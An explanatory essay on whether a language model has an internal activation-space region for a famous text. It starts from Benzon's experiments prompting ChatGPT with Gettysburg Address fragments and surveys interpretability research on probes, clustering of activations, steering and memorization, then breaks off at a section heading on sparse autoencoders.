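# Whether a language model has an internal region for a famous text that a topic cue can activate

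## The Gettysburg Address prompts and the conjecture they led to

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Some of these models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, can recite famous texts almost in full. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained models, have not settled how a model gets from a fragment of a text to the text itself. In September 2023, William Benzon, a writer and musician who keeps the blog New Savanna, wondered whether the model might have an internal region for famous speeches. He had found that ChatGPT could not identify the source of certain fragments of the Gettysburg Address until he told it that they came from a very well-known speech.

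The Gettysburg Address suits this sort of test because so many web pages reproduce it that any model trained on the web almost certainly had many copies in its training data. Abraham Lincoln gave the speech, which is about 270 words long, on November 19, 1863, at the dedication of a soldiers' cemetery. Benzon first pasted in the whole speech and asked ChatGPT whether it recognized the text. ChatGPT did, but described the complete text as the speech's opening. Benzon then picked twelve fragments and typed each one, without a question, into a new session so that no earlier exchange could help ChatGPT identify it.

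Four of the fragments come from the start of a sentence. Another four come from inside a sentence and begin and end at phrase boundaries. The last four begin or end inside a phrase. Benzon calls these "syntactically unruly", but "boundary-crossing" is plainer.

| Kind of fragment | Fragment | Did ChatGPT name the speech? | What it said about the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence opening | Four score and seven years ago | Yes | Right: the opening phrase |
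| Sentence opening | Now we are engaged in a great civil war | Yes | Wrong: "the opening line" (it is the second sentence) |
| Sentence opening | But, in a larger sense, we can not dedicate | Yes | Right: went on from there to the end of the speech |
| Sentence opening | It is for us the living | Yes | Wrong: "the opening phrase", though it quoted the right sentence |
| Phrase inside a sentence | a new nation, conceived in Liberty | Yes | Right: quoted the first sentence |
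| Phrase inside a sentence | to dedicate a portion of that field | No | Suggested a community garden, a playground, a soccer field |
| Phrase inside a sentence | to be dedicated here to the unfinished work | Yes | Wrong: quoted the end of the speech, which lacks the phrase |
| Phrase inside a sentence | we take increased devotion | Yes | Named the last sentence, rightly, but quoted a part of it that lacks the phrase |
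| Boundary-crossing | Liberty, and dedicated | No (Benzon gave no cue) | Explained "liberty" and "dedicated" as two separate ideas |
| Boundary-crossing | long endure. We are | Only after the cue | Wrong: quoted the end of the speech |
| Boundary-crossing | fought here have thus | Only after the cue | Right: quoted everything except the last sentence |
| Boundary-crossing | in vain—that this | Only after the cue | Half right: the quotation has "that this" and lacks "in vain" |

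Benzon added a topic cue, a hint about the kind of text a fragment comes from that doesn't quote any of it, as an afterthought. ChatGPT had responded to "long endure. We are" and "fought here have thus" by asking for more context, and to "in vain—that this" by explaining what "in vain" means. In the same session, Benzon replied to each response that the words were "a fragment from a very well-known speech". ChatGPT then named the Gettysburg Address all three times.

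It did so with varying confidence. It wrote that "long endure" was "indeed" from the speech, but the full sentence it supplied was the closing lines about a new birth of freedom and government of the people, which do not contain the phrase. It was less sure about "fought here have thus", saying that so short a fragment was difficult to place but that Benzon might possibly have the Gettysburg Address in mind. It then quoted the speech from "Four score" to "so nobly advanced", and the last line of that quotation contains the fragment. For "in vain—that this", it gave the closing lines again, starting just after the words "in vain".

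Benzon used these replies to distinguish between identifying a fragment (naming the text it comes from) and locating it (finding its place in that text). ChatGPT eventually traced ten of the twelve fragments to the speech, but it put only four of the ten squarely in the right place. Benzon noted only part of the pattern in the errors. In four replies, ChatGPT quoted a passage that lacks some or all of the fragment. All four passages come from the end of the speech, and three of them start with "that this nation, under God". Once ChatGPT had named the speech, it seems to have tended to produce the most quotable lines, whatever fragment Benzon had typed.

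He had tried something similar the day before on Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. For *To be or not* (2023) he typed thirteen snippets, again in separate sessions. Four of them begin a line, and ChatGPT linked all four to the play, although it invented the rest of the line for "That flesh is heir to". Of nine snippets from inside a line, Benzon counts two successes in his summary, and his record has a third if one includes "does make cowards of us all", which he tried because the same phrase without "does" had failed.

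The Hamlet results fit the Gettysburg ones only loosely. ChatGPT missed "others that we know not of", which is a complete phrase, but immediately identified "country from whose bourn", which cuts across two phrases. This may be because people now rarely use "bourn" except when quoting this line. Hints helped here too, though they were much broader. In a session Benzon had written up about a week earlier, ChatGPT failed on "and sweat under a", and he told it that the phrase came from Hamlet's famous soliloquy. It responded with the soliloquy's first five lines, which do not contain the phrase.

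Benzon makes the conjecture in passing in *Notes on ChatGPT's "memory" for strings and for events*, his attempt to make sense of the results. He recalls that ChatGPT could identify the unruly fragments once it "knew" that they came from a famous speech, and adds that "perhaps there's a 'famous speech' region in its activation space". A few paragraphs earlier, he says that he does not really know what is going on and is willing to speculate a little. He does not say what such a region would consist of or how anyone might find it. Most of the surrounding discussion compares the model's recall to human associative memory, in which a part of something brings back the whole.

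### From a fragment to a point in activation space

"Activation space" is a technical term that is easiest to explain by following one of Benzon's fragments, "fought here have thus", through a model.

The model first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that it reads and predicts one at a time. Each token has a fixed number. *guessing the next number* (2025), a post on Freethought Blogs, gives examples from ChatGPT-4o's list: 720 is "Re", 29,823 is "pro" and 178,593 is " Spreadsheet", including the leading space. Short common words are usually single tokens, so "fought here have thus" is about four tokens.

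The model uses these numbers to compute the probability that each token on its list comes next, given all the tokens so far. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a token that means "stop". The choice normally involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies. For example, Benzon typed "Johnstown flood, 1889" on two occasions and received two differently worded accounts.

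Training adjusts the model, over an enormous body of text, to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. In Lincoln's speech, the token after "fought here have thus" is "far". A model might well predict "far" without having been trained on the speech, since "have thus far" is ordinary English. Predicting the next words, "so nobly advanced", would be much better evidence that the model had memorized the speech.

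Prediction runs in one direction only. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, give an example from the American national anthem. GPT-4 could supply the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but when they asked for the line before it, the answer was consistently wrong. In their notation, a text has a left part S_l and a right part S_r, and a model that has learned the text can readily find

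S_r = the s with the highest P(s | S_l),

because that is the very thing training rewards. To go backwards, it would have to take every possible left part s, work out P(S_r | s) × P(s), and keep the best. There are far too many candidates to try. A fragment from the middle of a speech, typed alone, lacks the words that stood to its left every time the model met it in training.

A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. At first, the list at "thus" reflects little besides that word. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Part of the layer, the attention mechanism, also brings in information from earlier positions, so in later layers the list at "thus" reflects "fought", "here" and "have" as well. The model computes its probabilities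 for the next token from the list produced by the last layer.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. There are a great many of them, and some are easy to look at individually. For example, *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) shows the first sentence of the Gettysburg Address with its tokens coloured by the activation of a single neuron, one small computing unit in layer 10, on a scale from −6 to 2.

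Suppose the residual stream at one position holds 4,000 numbers, a realistic figure for a mid-sized model. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 4,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. This is called activation space, and each point in it is a possible value of the residual stream at one layer. The state at "thus" is at one point when the prompt is only "Fought here have thus", and at another when the first two thirds of the speech come before those four words. A region, in the sense Benzon needs, is a bounded part of this space where the states produced by related prompts gather. His guess would then be that talk of famous speeches moves the model's state into one such region, and that the Gettysburg Address is easy to reach from there.

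Benzon gave his cue after the fragment. In a model that processes text from left to right, later words cannot change the activations at earlier positions, so the activations at "fought", "here", "have" and "thus" were the same after the cue as before it. If the cue moved any activations into a region, it did so at the words of the cue itself and at the start of ChatGPT's second reply, where the model could draw on both the fragment and the cue.

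### Where a recited text comes from

Activations last only as long as the computation that produces them. Between conversations, only the weights remain, which are the numbers set by training. When ChatGPT recites the speech in a new session with no copy of it in the prompt, the words must somehow be recoverable from the weights. The computation would therefore pass through a "famous speech" region in activation space on its way to producing the speech, and finding that region would not show where the speech is stored.

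*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference to identify which training texts influenced a given prediction. Most methods estimate how the weights would have differed without a certain text. *STRIDE* leaves the weights unchanged and learns small corrections, computed from the activations, that imitate the effect of training on different batches of texts. Researchers can thus study the traces of training data in either the weights or the activations, but only the traces in the weights persist from one prompt to the next.

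Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to continue a passage word for word as it appeared in the training data, and it can extend far beyond the length of a short speech. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that a model with public weights, given the nineteen-word first line of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", produced 10,039 words of nearly exact text, about the first 68 percent of the essay.

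Repetition in the training data has a lot to do with this. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) classifies a memorized passage as a candidate for "recitation" if the training data holds more than five copies of it. One of its examples is a Bible verse with 175 copies. Benzon, who had no access to any training data, similarly reasoned that Hamlet's soliloquy must have appeared many times in ChatGPT's training data for the model to return it from the first six words.

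There is more direct evidence for the Gettysburg Address. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) includes a test case that uses the speech's first two sentences as the prompt and the next three as the completion. The method estimates how much each of a large set of training texts contributed to the completion. For a model with 52 billion parameters (weights), the highest-scoring text contains the same passage between a remark about brother fighting brother and the exclamation "FEAR THE LORD YE HIS PEOPLE!" The wording differs slightly, with "upon this continent" where the prompt has "on this continent". The speech appears on the web in several versions and alongside many kinds of text.

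ChatGPT's recitation departed slightly from Lincoln's text at the start. Given "But, in a larger sense, we can not dedicate", it continued with "Nor consecrate, nor hallow this ground", where Lincoln has "we can not consecrate—we can not hallow—this ground". After that it kept to his words down to the last line, apart from minor differences in punctuation. ChatGPT continued only this one of the twelve fragments. It replied to the others as messages, as a chat product is trained to do. So the prompts did not test whether the underlying model, if it were only predicting the next token, would have continued "fought here have thus" with "far so nobly advanced". A model could conceivably do that and still fail to name the speech when given the fragment as a message.

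### How much the twelve prompts can bear

Benzon presented this work as exploration and said that more observations were needed. The samples are very small. ChatGPT identified four of four fragments in the first group, three of four in the second and none of four in the third, so the first two groups differ by a single reply, about playgrounds. He ran each fragment once. Since replies vary from run to run, a second try might have reversed the failure on "to dedicate a portion of that field" or the success on "we take increased devotion". The one snippet he ran twice, "make cowards of us all" from the Hamlet set, failed both times.

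The groups also differ in length. The sentence openings have six to nine words and the phrases four to eight, while no boundary-crossing fragment has more than four. Shorter fragments give a model less information, wherever they begin and end. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because "we take increased devotion" has four words and succeeded, but there are too few fragments to separate the effect of length from the effect of crossing a boundary.

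The most serious gap in the evidence for the conjecture is the lack of control fragments. Every fragment given with the cue came from the Gettysburg Address, so a system that answered "the Gettysburg Address" to any mention of a very well-known speech would also have scored three out of three. The quotations do little to rule this out, since two of the three were the closing lines and the third began at the start of the speech. "In vain—that this" does share two words with the passage ChatGPT quoted in reply, but ChatGPT had quoted the same passage in reply to "long endure. We are". Testing what the fragments contributed would require giving the cue with fragments of other famous speeches, with invented fragments in the same style, and with no fragment. A plain "try again" would also be a useful control, because the cue came with a second attempt. If ChatGPT gave the Gettysburg Address every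 time, the fragments would not be needed to explain its answers.

Benzon could see only the replies of a commercial product, not the model's activations, because OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-3.5, the model he believed the product used. The replies are consistent with a region for famous speeches, but they are equally consistent with several other arrangements, including one in which the words "very well-known speech" make "Gettysburg" a likely next token.

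No one seems to have published a repetition of these prompts on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later test, by Nwadike and colleagues, used GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B and about fifty familiar texts, mostly nursery rhymes, with a few speeches such as Martin Luther King's "I have a dream". They first asked the model for the lines surrounding a given line, then for the line just before it. With that first step, both models found the preceding sentence in every text. This suggests that ChatGPT did so badly at the locating task in 2023 partly because it was asked for the place before the passage was in its context. But Nwadike and colleagues used complete, intelligible sentences rather than fragments, and the Gettysburg Address is not among the texts they list.

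Repeating the experiment exactly is probably impossible. ChatGPT has changed many times since the summer of 2023, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which was released after Benzon's tests. Current models are far stronger and may well identify the speech from "fought here have thus" with no help. Web search would need to be off in any new test, because a search engine can match a four-word quotation without the model recalling the speech.

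## What a region for a famous text could mean

Benzon put his conjecture in half a sentence and left the argument behind it unstated. It seems to run like this:

1. Given only a boundary-crossing fragment, ChatGPT did not name the Gettysburg Address.
2. Given the same fragment and a cue that names no text, it did.
3. So the cue gave the model access to something that other successful prompts for the speech, such as its opening words, also reach.
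4. That something is a region of activation space.

Benzon observed the failure and the later success, though only once for each fragment. The shared access and the region are inferences, and either could be wrong even if a careful repetition confirmed what he saw.

The inference to shared access assumes that the cue worked by indicating a kind of text. But Benzon had typed the fragments without a question, so the cue also made clear that he wanted the source. A reply such as "this is a fragment of a longer text; which one?" would set the same task without naming the genre. If ChatGPT did equally well with that reply, the mention of a speech would not explain the cue's effect. The cue might also work by a route that no other prompt for the speech uses. "Very well-known speech" makes a handful of titles likely, "fought here" favours one about a battle, and the two together could produce "Gettysburg",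 whereas the prompt "Four score and seven years ago" does not require those steps.

If different prompts do lead to something shared, it could still be a direction rather than a region. A direction is a line through activation space along which some property of the input increases, and it has no boundary. The prompts could also share a pattern spread over several token positions. Or they could lead to quite different states and share only the weights that turn those states into the same words.

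### A state that leads to the words

Activations, unlike weights, do not outlast a computation, so the region could not be where the model stores the speech. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, makes a related distinction between memorization, in which the model's weights hold the text in some form, and extraction, in which the model actually reproduces the text in its output. A region would lie between the two. A point in it is a list of numbers that leads to "Four score and seven years ago" only because of the weights in the later layers, and the same list would lead to something else in a different model.

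A program outside the model can, however, save activations, or a vector computed from them, and add them back in a later session. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) studies a memory of this kind that holds information about users. The model still needs its weights to turn the saved numbers into text.

Benzon proposed something similar for human memory ten years before his ChatGPT prompts. In *Bleg memory for serial order* (2013), he considered people who could recount a day's events only by starting from the morning. He suggested that they might store the day as a system in which each state evolves out of the previous ones, so that recalling it means running the system from the beginning. Starting anywhere else would require a "snapshot" of the system's state at that point. In a language model, the snapshot would be a set of activations, and the model would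 use its weights to compute the next state from it. A region for the Gettysburg Address would then be a set of snapshots, close together in activation space, from which the model would produce the same speech.

Such a region would have to contain different states for different places in the speech. The state just before "score" must differ from the state just before "perish", because the model must predict a different word from each. This would fit Benzon's observation that ChatGPT could identify a fragment but fail to locate it in the text, since the state might be in the right region but at the wrong spot. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, similarly describe activations as a region plus an offset from its centre. However, their regions correspond to single words and to topics such as films, and they did not look for individual texts.

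### One text, one genre or all recitation

"A 'famous speech' region" could mean at least three things, and each gives a different account of what the cue did.

A text region would hold the states that lead the model to produce one particular text. The cue and the fragment together would move the model's state into the region for the Gettysburg Address, and other speeches would have their own regions. A genre region would hold the states produced by speeches in general. The cue would move the model's state into that region, but something else, either the words of the fragment or how often Lincoln's speech appears on the web, would have to determine which speech the model produces. A recitation state would be present whenever the model reproduces memorized text of any kind. In that case, the cue would switch ChatGPT from commenting on a phrase to reciting, and the genre would hardly matter.

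Three texts are enough to separate these. One is the Gettysburg Address. Another is an obscure speech in the same style, say an address that a county judge gave at a different soldiers' cemetery and that survives in one scanned newspaper. The last is the MIT licence, a short permission notice that programmers paste into their code, so that the web is full of copies. If a researcher prompts a model with the opening lines of each, the state should fall inside or outside the region as follows:

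| Opening lines of | Text region for the Gettysburg Address | Genre region for speeches | Recitation state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gettysburg Address | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| The obscure speech | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| The MIT licence | Outside | Outside | Inside |

The licence is a realistic example. AIhub's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* (2021) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduced entire software licences, Donald Trump's speeches, passages from the Bible and the Quran, and the first 800 digits of pi. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) includes part of the Apache licence among its examples of memorized text. A recitation state would have to cover all of these texts.

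Benzon's phrase "famous speech" is hard to place in the table because the genre column ignores fame. A region for famous speeches only would include the Gettysburg Address and exclude both the obscure speech and the licence, exactly as a text region would. Distinguishing the two requires a fourth text that is another famous speech, such as Martin Luther King's "I have a dream". It's also possible that no separate region for famous speeches exists, and that "famous speech" is just where a genre region and a recitation state overlap. Changing the wording of the cue could help here, since "a fragment from a speech" keeps the genre and drops the fame, while "a fragment from a very well-known text" keeps the fame and drops the genre.

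A model could imitate the genre of a famous text without reproducing the text itself, as one small result illustrates. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, for the opening lines of the first Harry Potter novel while pushing its activations along various features. A feature is a direction that an automatic method finds and a second model labels. When they pushed hard along a feature labelled "Famous quotes or phrases from Shakespeare's works", Gemma produced imitation Shakespeare, with lines such as "This is the very foul deuced chance!" A label that mentions famous quotations therefore does not guarantee that the model will quote. However, this was a single output from a heavily disturbed model that had been asked for something else, so it does not show that the feature is useless for recalling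 Shakespeare.

### Five tests for a region

To test any of these ideas, a researcher needs to say what counts as being in the region and what ought to follow. Let h(p) be the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the last token position of prompt p, just before the model begins its answer. Let T be the text, R the proposed region and μ its centre, and let ν be the centre of the states that ordinary prompts produce. L(p) is the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text after prompt p. It is a sum over the tokens t₁, t₂, … of the text:

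L(p) = log P(t₁ | p) + log P(t₂ | p, t₁) + log P(t₃ | p, t₁, t₂) + …

L(p; x) is the same quantity after the researcher replaces the state h(p) with x. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the state moves.

| Test | Plain statement | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | Prompts for the text produce states in the region | h(p) ∈ R for nearly every prompt p for the text |
| Exclusion | Other prompts do not | h(q) ∉ R for nearly every other prompt q |
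| Sharing | Differently worded prompts for the text share one region | If R is drawn from prompts with one wording, h(p) ∈ R for nearly every prompt p with another |
| Moving in | Moving a state into the region makes the text more likely | L(q; (1 − α)h(q) + αμ) > L(q) |
| Moving out | Moving a state out of the region makes the text less likely | L(p; (1 − α)h(p) + αν) < L(p) |

These are written for a text region. For a genre region or a recitation state, different prompts should fall inside, as the earlier table shows.

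Membership in R needs a rule. Shafran and colleagues supply one that would do. They model activation space as thousands of overlapping clouds, where cloud k has a weight π_k, a centre μ_k and a spread C_k, and they compute the share of responsibility that each cloud has for a state h:

r_k(h) = π_k N(h; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_i π_i N(h; μ_i, C_i)

N is a bell curve in many dimensions, so r_k(h) is close to 1 when cloud k fits the state h much better than the other clouds do. One could count h as inside R when r_k(h) is above one half or, if a single cloud is too small, add up the values of r_k(h) for several neighbouring clouds.

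Under landing and exclusion, Benzon's fragment "Fought here have thus" should produce a state outside the region on its own and a state inside it when followed by the cue. The comparison set should also include near misses, such as questions about the Civil War and passages from Lincoln's other speeches, because a set of only recipes and weather reports would not distinguish a region for the Gettysburg Address from one for nineteenth-century American politics.

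If a region can have any shape, it can be made to pass both tests on any set of prompts by drawing a tiny bubble around each state that belongs inside. Researchers face the same problem when they train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property of the input from a model's activations. They allow only simple functions, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adopts the same restriction. That isn't enough here, because when each state is a list of 4,000 numbers, even a flat boundary can almost always separate any forty prompts from any other forty. The boundary therefore also has to work on prompts that weren't used to draw it.

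The sharing test is even stricter. The prompts used to define the region might all quote the opening of the speech, while the new prompts ask for Lincoln's words at the dedication of a cemetery in Pennsylvania. If the new prompts also produce states in the region, shared wording can't be the reason.

To move a model's state into a region, Shafran and colleagues already use the formula in the table, which they apply to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, to shift states toward the centres of their regions. A rise in L(q) would not mean much by itself, since a text can become a thousand times more likely and still be very improbable. Reciting the speech would be more convincing evidence. Cooper gives the usual minimum for a claim of extraction as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, of text that the prompt does not contain or give away. The first sentence of the Gettysburg Address,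 at 30 words, would fall short. However, once a model has produced "Four score and seven years ago", those words strongly prompt the rest, so the intervention would matter mostly for the first few tokens.

Moving a state out of the proposed region has to make the speech less likely by more than a random push of the same size does, because strong random pushes can also disrupt recall. In experiments on Gemma, Suri and colleagues asked for the openings of 40 well-known books in 100 runs, each time pushing the activations along a randomly chosen feature with a random strength. Recall dropped sharply whenever the push was strong in either direction, and they found no particular feature responsible. The steered text was also harder to predict, with an average perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) 1.9 times that of the normal output.

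### Why reading a state is not enough

A region can pass landing and exclusion perfectly and still have no effect on what the model produces. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three intermediate values, i + j, i + j + k and k. Its output is

0 × (i + j) + 1 × (i + j + k) + 0 × k.

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers i + j exactly for every input. But changing that value from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9, because the network multiplies it by zero.

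Large models have the same problem in a less clear-cut form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, and that later layers may never use what the probe detects. A region that seems to be for the Gettysburg Address could be for solemn, old-fashioned prose in general, and the model might recite the speech without using that region.

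*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found a wide gap of this kind in models that infer a task from worked examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100 percent accuracy, but changing the activations at a single position made the model switch to the other task 0 percent of the time. The model switched only when the researchers intervened at nearly all the positions together. So if moving one state into the proposed region fails to bring out the speech, the relevant information may still be there, spread over the fragment and the cue.

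There is a geometric reason to expect the two kinds of test to come apart. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, change a state h by adding

Δh = −β (u · h) v,

where u is the direction that detects a state associated with verbatim recall, v is the direction of the correction and β sets its strength. They keep u and v separate because detection depends on how the activations are distributed, while the effect of a correction depends on how the output responds to it. Using both, they reduced the share of test passages that Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, completed word for word from 89.31 to 6.96 percent. Its perplexity on other text rose from 19.46 to 29.15, so the correction also damaged ordinary prediction. The result is closest to the moving-out test for a recitation state, and it leaves open whether any single text has a region.

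*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, as an example of a model with a representation that passes an intervention test. Researchers used probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they edited the activations to change a square's colour, the model's output changed to fit the altered board.

Even a successful intervention on the Gettysburg Address might not show which kind of region the researcher had found. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that if removing property A and removing property B change a model's behaviour in the same way, the experiment can't show which one was responsible. Lincoln's speech would become less likely whether the intervention pushed the model's internal state out of a text region, a genre region or a recitation state. To distinguish these,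 the researcher would have to apply the same push while the model was reciting "I have a dream" and the MIT licence. If only the Gettysburg Address becomes less likely, that favours a text region. If both speeches do but the licence doesn't, that favours a genre region. If all three do, that favours a recitation state, provided that the model can still write ordinary prose.

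## How activation space divides by topic, and a feature for speeches

The five tests for a region assume that a model's states gather into regions. They might not, since many interpretability methods treat concepts as directions, which have no boundaries. Shafran and colleagues looked for regions in two small open models without deciding beforehand what the regions should be about, and many of those they found correspond to topics.

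### Fitting clouds to 100 million states

Their overlapping clouds come from a method called a mixture of factor analyzers, which describes each state h in cloud k as

h = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the cloud's centre, or centroid, W_k is a short list of directions in which its states tend to differ from one another, z gives the position of this particular state along each of them, and ε is leftover noise. Every cloud has its own directions. They determine the spread C_k in the formula for a cloud's share of responsibility, r_k(h):

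C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

The term Ψ is the noise variance, which is the same for all clouds. Shafran and colleagues allowed ten directions per cloud, mostly to keep the computation manageable. A full description of one cloud's spread in 4,000 dimensions would take about eight million numbers, while ten directions take 40,000.

Because the formula includes the spread, a state doesn't always belong to the cloud with the nearest centre. In one dimension, suppose a tight cloud has centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and a loose cloud has centre 10 and standard deviation 4. A state at 4 is closer to the tight cloud's centre, but it is four standard deviations from that centre and only one and a half from the loose cloud's. If the clouds have equal weight, the loose one gets more than 99 percent of the responsibility.

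Shafran and colleagues fitted the clouds without using any information about topics. They ran text from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes, through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and recorded residual-stream states about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. They ran an ordinary clustering algorithm on four million of these states to get the starting centres. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions, weights and noise to maximise the probability the mixture gave to 100 million recorded states. They did this with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds for each layer, producing twelve mixtures.

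### Themes, single words and neighbourhoods

To interpret a cloud, the researchers collected 25 snippets of text whose states fitted it well. GPT-5-mini then classified the cloud as broad (covering a theme) or narrow (covering a particular word or pattern). Three people checked 29 of these classifications, and all three agreed with every one.

One broad cloud in Llama covers film and fiction genres. Moving a state toward its centre makes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and three of its directions separate fantasy, television and detective stories. A narrow cloud in the same model is centred on the word "National", and its directions separate the word's contexts, such as historic registers, sports leagues and committees.

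As the number of clouds grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's were still mostly broad at 32,000. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may be part of the reason, but they did not test this. The contrast between the models matters for Benzon's conjecture because a region for speeches is more plausible in a model like Llama. In a model that groups states mainly by the current word, the state at "fought" in the Gettysburg Address would be near the state at "fought" in a boxing report, and the speech as a whole would be scattered over hundreds of clouds.

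Even a single theme often takes up more than one cloud. Happiness and surprise, for example, have separate clouds within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. For 670 clouds from the mixtures of 8,000, GPT-5-mini compared each cloud with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the theme in 61 percent of cases, at least two did in 36 percent, and all three did in 20 percent. A region for speeches could therefore consist of several adjacent clouds, and a researcher who tested only one of them might miss it. But 39 percent of the clouds shared a theme with none of their three nearest neighbours, so closeness in activation space is only a rough guide to theme.

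Shafran and colleagues print no example of a cloud for speeches or for an individual text. This is weak evidence against a text region because their method could easily have missed one. With 32,000 clouds and 100 million states, the average cloud accounts for about 3,000 states. The Gettysburg Address supplies only about 300, one for each token, so it would take about ten copies to fill an average cloud. If a token is about four bytes of text, the recorded states cover only about one two-thousandth of the Pile, which would need to contain about 20,000 copies of the speech for ten to turn up in the sample. Some clouds are smaller than average, so fewer copies might be enough, but the sample was still far too small for most individual texts.

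Shafran and colleagues point out that if states of some kind were rare or absent in the sample, the method may still assign such a state to the nearest cloud, even if it fits that cloud badly. The shares r_k(h) always add up to 1, so one cloud can get nearly all the responsibility just because the others fit even worse. A membership test that counts a state as inside a cloud when r_k(h) is above one half must therefore also check that the state fits the cloud well in absolute terms.

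Both problems would be smaller if a researcher fitted a mixture to states from a few hundred famous and obscure texts. Shafran and colleagues did something similar for two benchmark tasks, fitting between 25 and 250 clouds using only the benchmarks' own prompts. One task was to edit the activations to change a single attribute of a named entity, such as its continent. In Gemma, using only the centres of the clouds worked about as well as using the centres and directions together, and the score for continents was 86 either way. The other task was to change which position in a list of multiple-choice answers the model pointed to. The score on that task fell from 80 to 39 when they used only the centres.

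So in this model, the cloud a state fell in reflected a general attribute of the input, while the position in a list depended on the state's offset within that cloud. If famous texts worked the same way, the cloud might determine which text the model has identified, and the offset might determine the place in it. This is an analogy from multiple-choice questions, and no one has tested it on a memorized text.

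### Pushing a model toward a topic

The clouds also affect what the models write. Shafran and colleagues gave each model the prompt "I think that" and moved its state toward the centre of a cloud, using the interpolation from the moving-in test. They did this for 250 randomly chosen clouds from each mixture, at a range of strengths. GPT-4o-mini then scored the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the cloud's description.

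Moving toward a centre worked better than pushing along a single feature in most settings. The median score roughly doubled in Gemma and rose by about a third in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. Using more clouds brought no consistent improvement. The text was slightly less fluent on average than with the other methods, so the higher scores came from staying closer to the topic.

Plain prompting did even better. The prompt began "In the following sentences I will discuss the concept:" and then named the concept, which amounts to a topic cue. A few words in the prompt can therefore set a small model's topic more effectively than moving its state toward the centre of a cloud, but this doesn't show that the prompt works by moving the state into a region. The scoring also rewarded text about a topic, so a fluent paragraph about Lincoln would have scored as well as a quotation from him.

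### Regions with edges

A cloud fades out gradually, and the output need not change at any particular distance from its centre. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, had earlier looked for regions of a different kind, within which the output hardly changes. They took two prompts and saved the state at the last token of each, just after the first layer. Call these states a and b. They then ran the first prompt again with its state replaced by a point on the line between the two:

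a + α(b − a), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1

Replacing activations in this way is called activation patching. If F(x) is the model's final-layer state when x takes the place of the original, the change in the output is

d(α) = ‖F(a) − F(a + α(b − a))‖

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very". As α increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, barely changed at first, then changed sharply over a short range and levelled off. Janiak and colleagues interpret the sharp change as the boundary between two stable regions. For a pair of similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which they take to mean that both states were in the same region. The inference is weaker for similar pairs, because the curves plot each change as a fraction of the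 total, so they can't be used to tell whether the total was small.

Janiak and colleagues found the same pattern for unrelated prompts when they repeated the procedure with 1,000 pairs of ten-token excerpts from English books, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. In untrained models the output changed almost linearly, and the jumps developed during training. They report similar results for several other model families, with Gemma as a notable exception.

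They suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, but their examples fit at least as well with a narrower explanation, that the regions follow differences in the predicted next token. "Was very" and "was in" continue the same sentence about the same house, but different kinds of words can follow them, and the model predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. In another pair, a woman picks up the phone to call "her" or "him", and the top prediction changes from "mom" to a full stop. In these cases the boundary separates different predictions within a single topic. There are only three such pairs and three similar ones, and the contrast between the two sets was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

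If the states that lead to the Gettysburg Address formed a stable region, a weak hint would have almost no effect, and a slightly stronger one could suddenly bring out the speech. Benzon's exchanges look like this, since ChatGPT went straight from asking for more context to naming the source. But a written reply either names the speech or doesn't, so the change would look abrupt even if the underlying probability had risen smoothly. Testing for a boundary would require measuring the log-probability of the speech at many values of α, because a single small push could fall short of the boundary and make it seem that the region has no effect.

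### Sparse autoencoders and the Gemma feature

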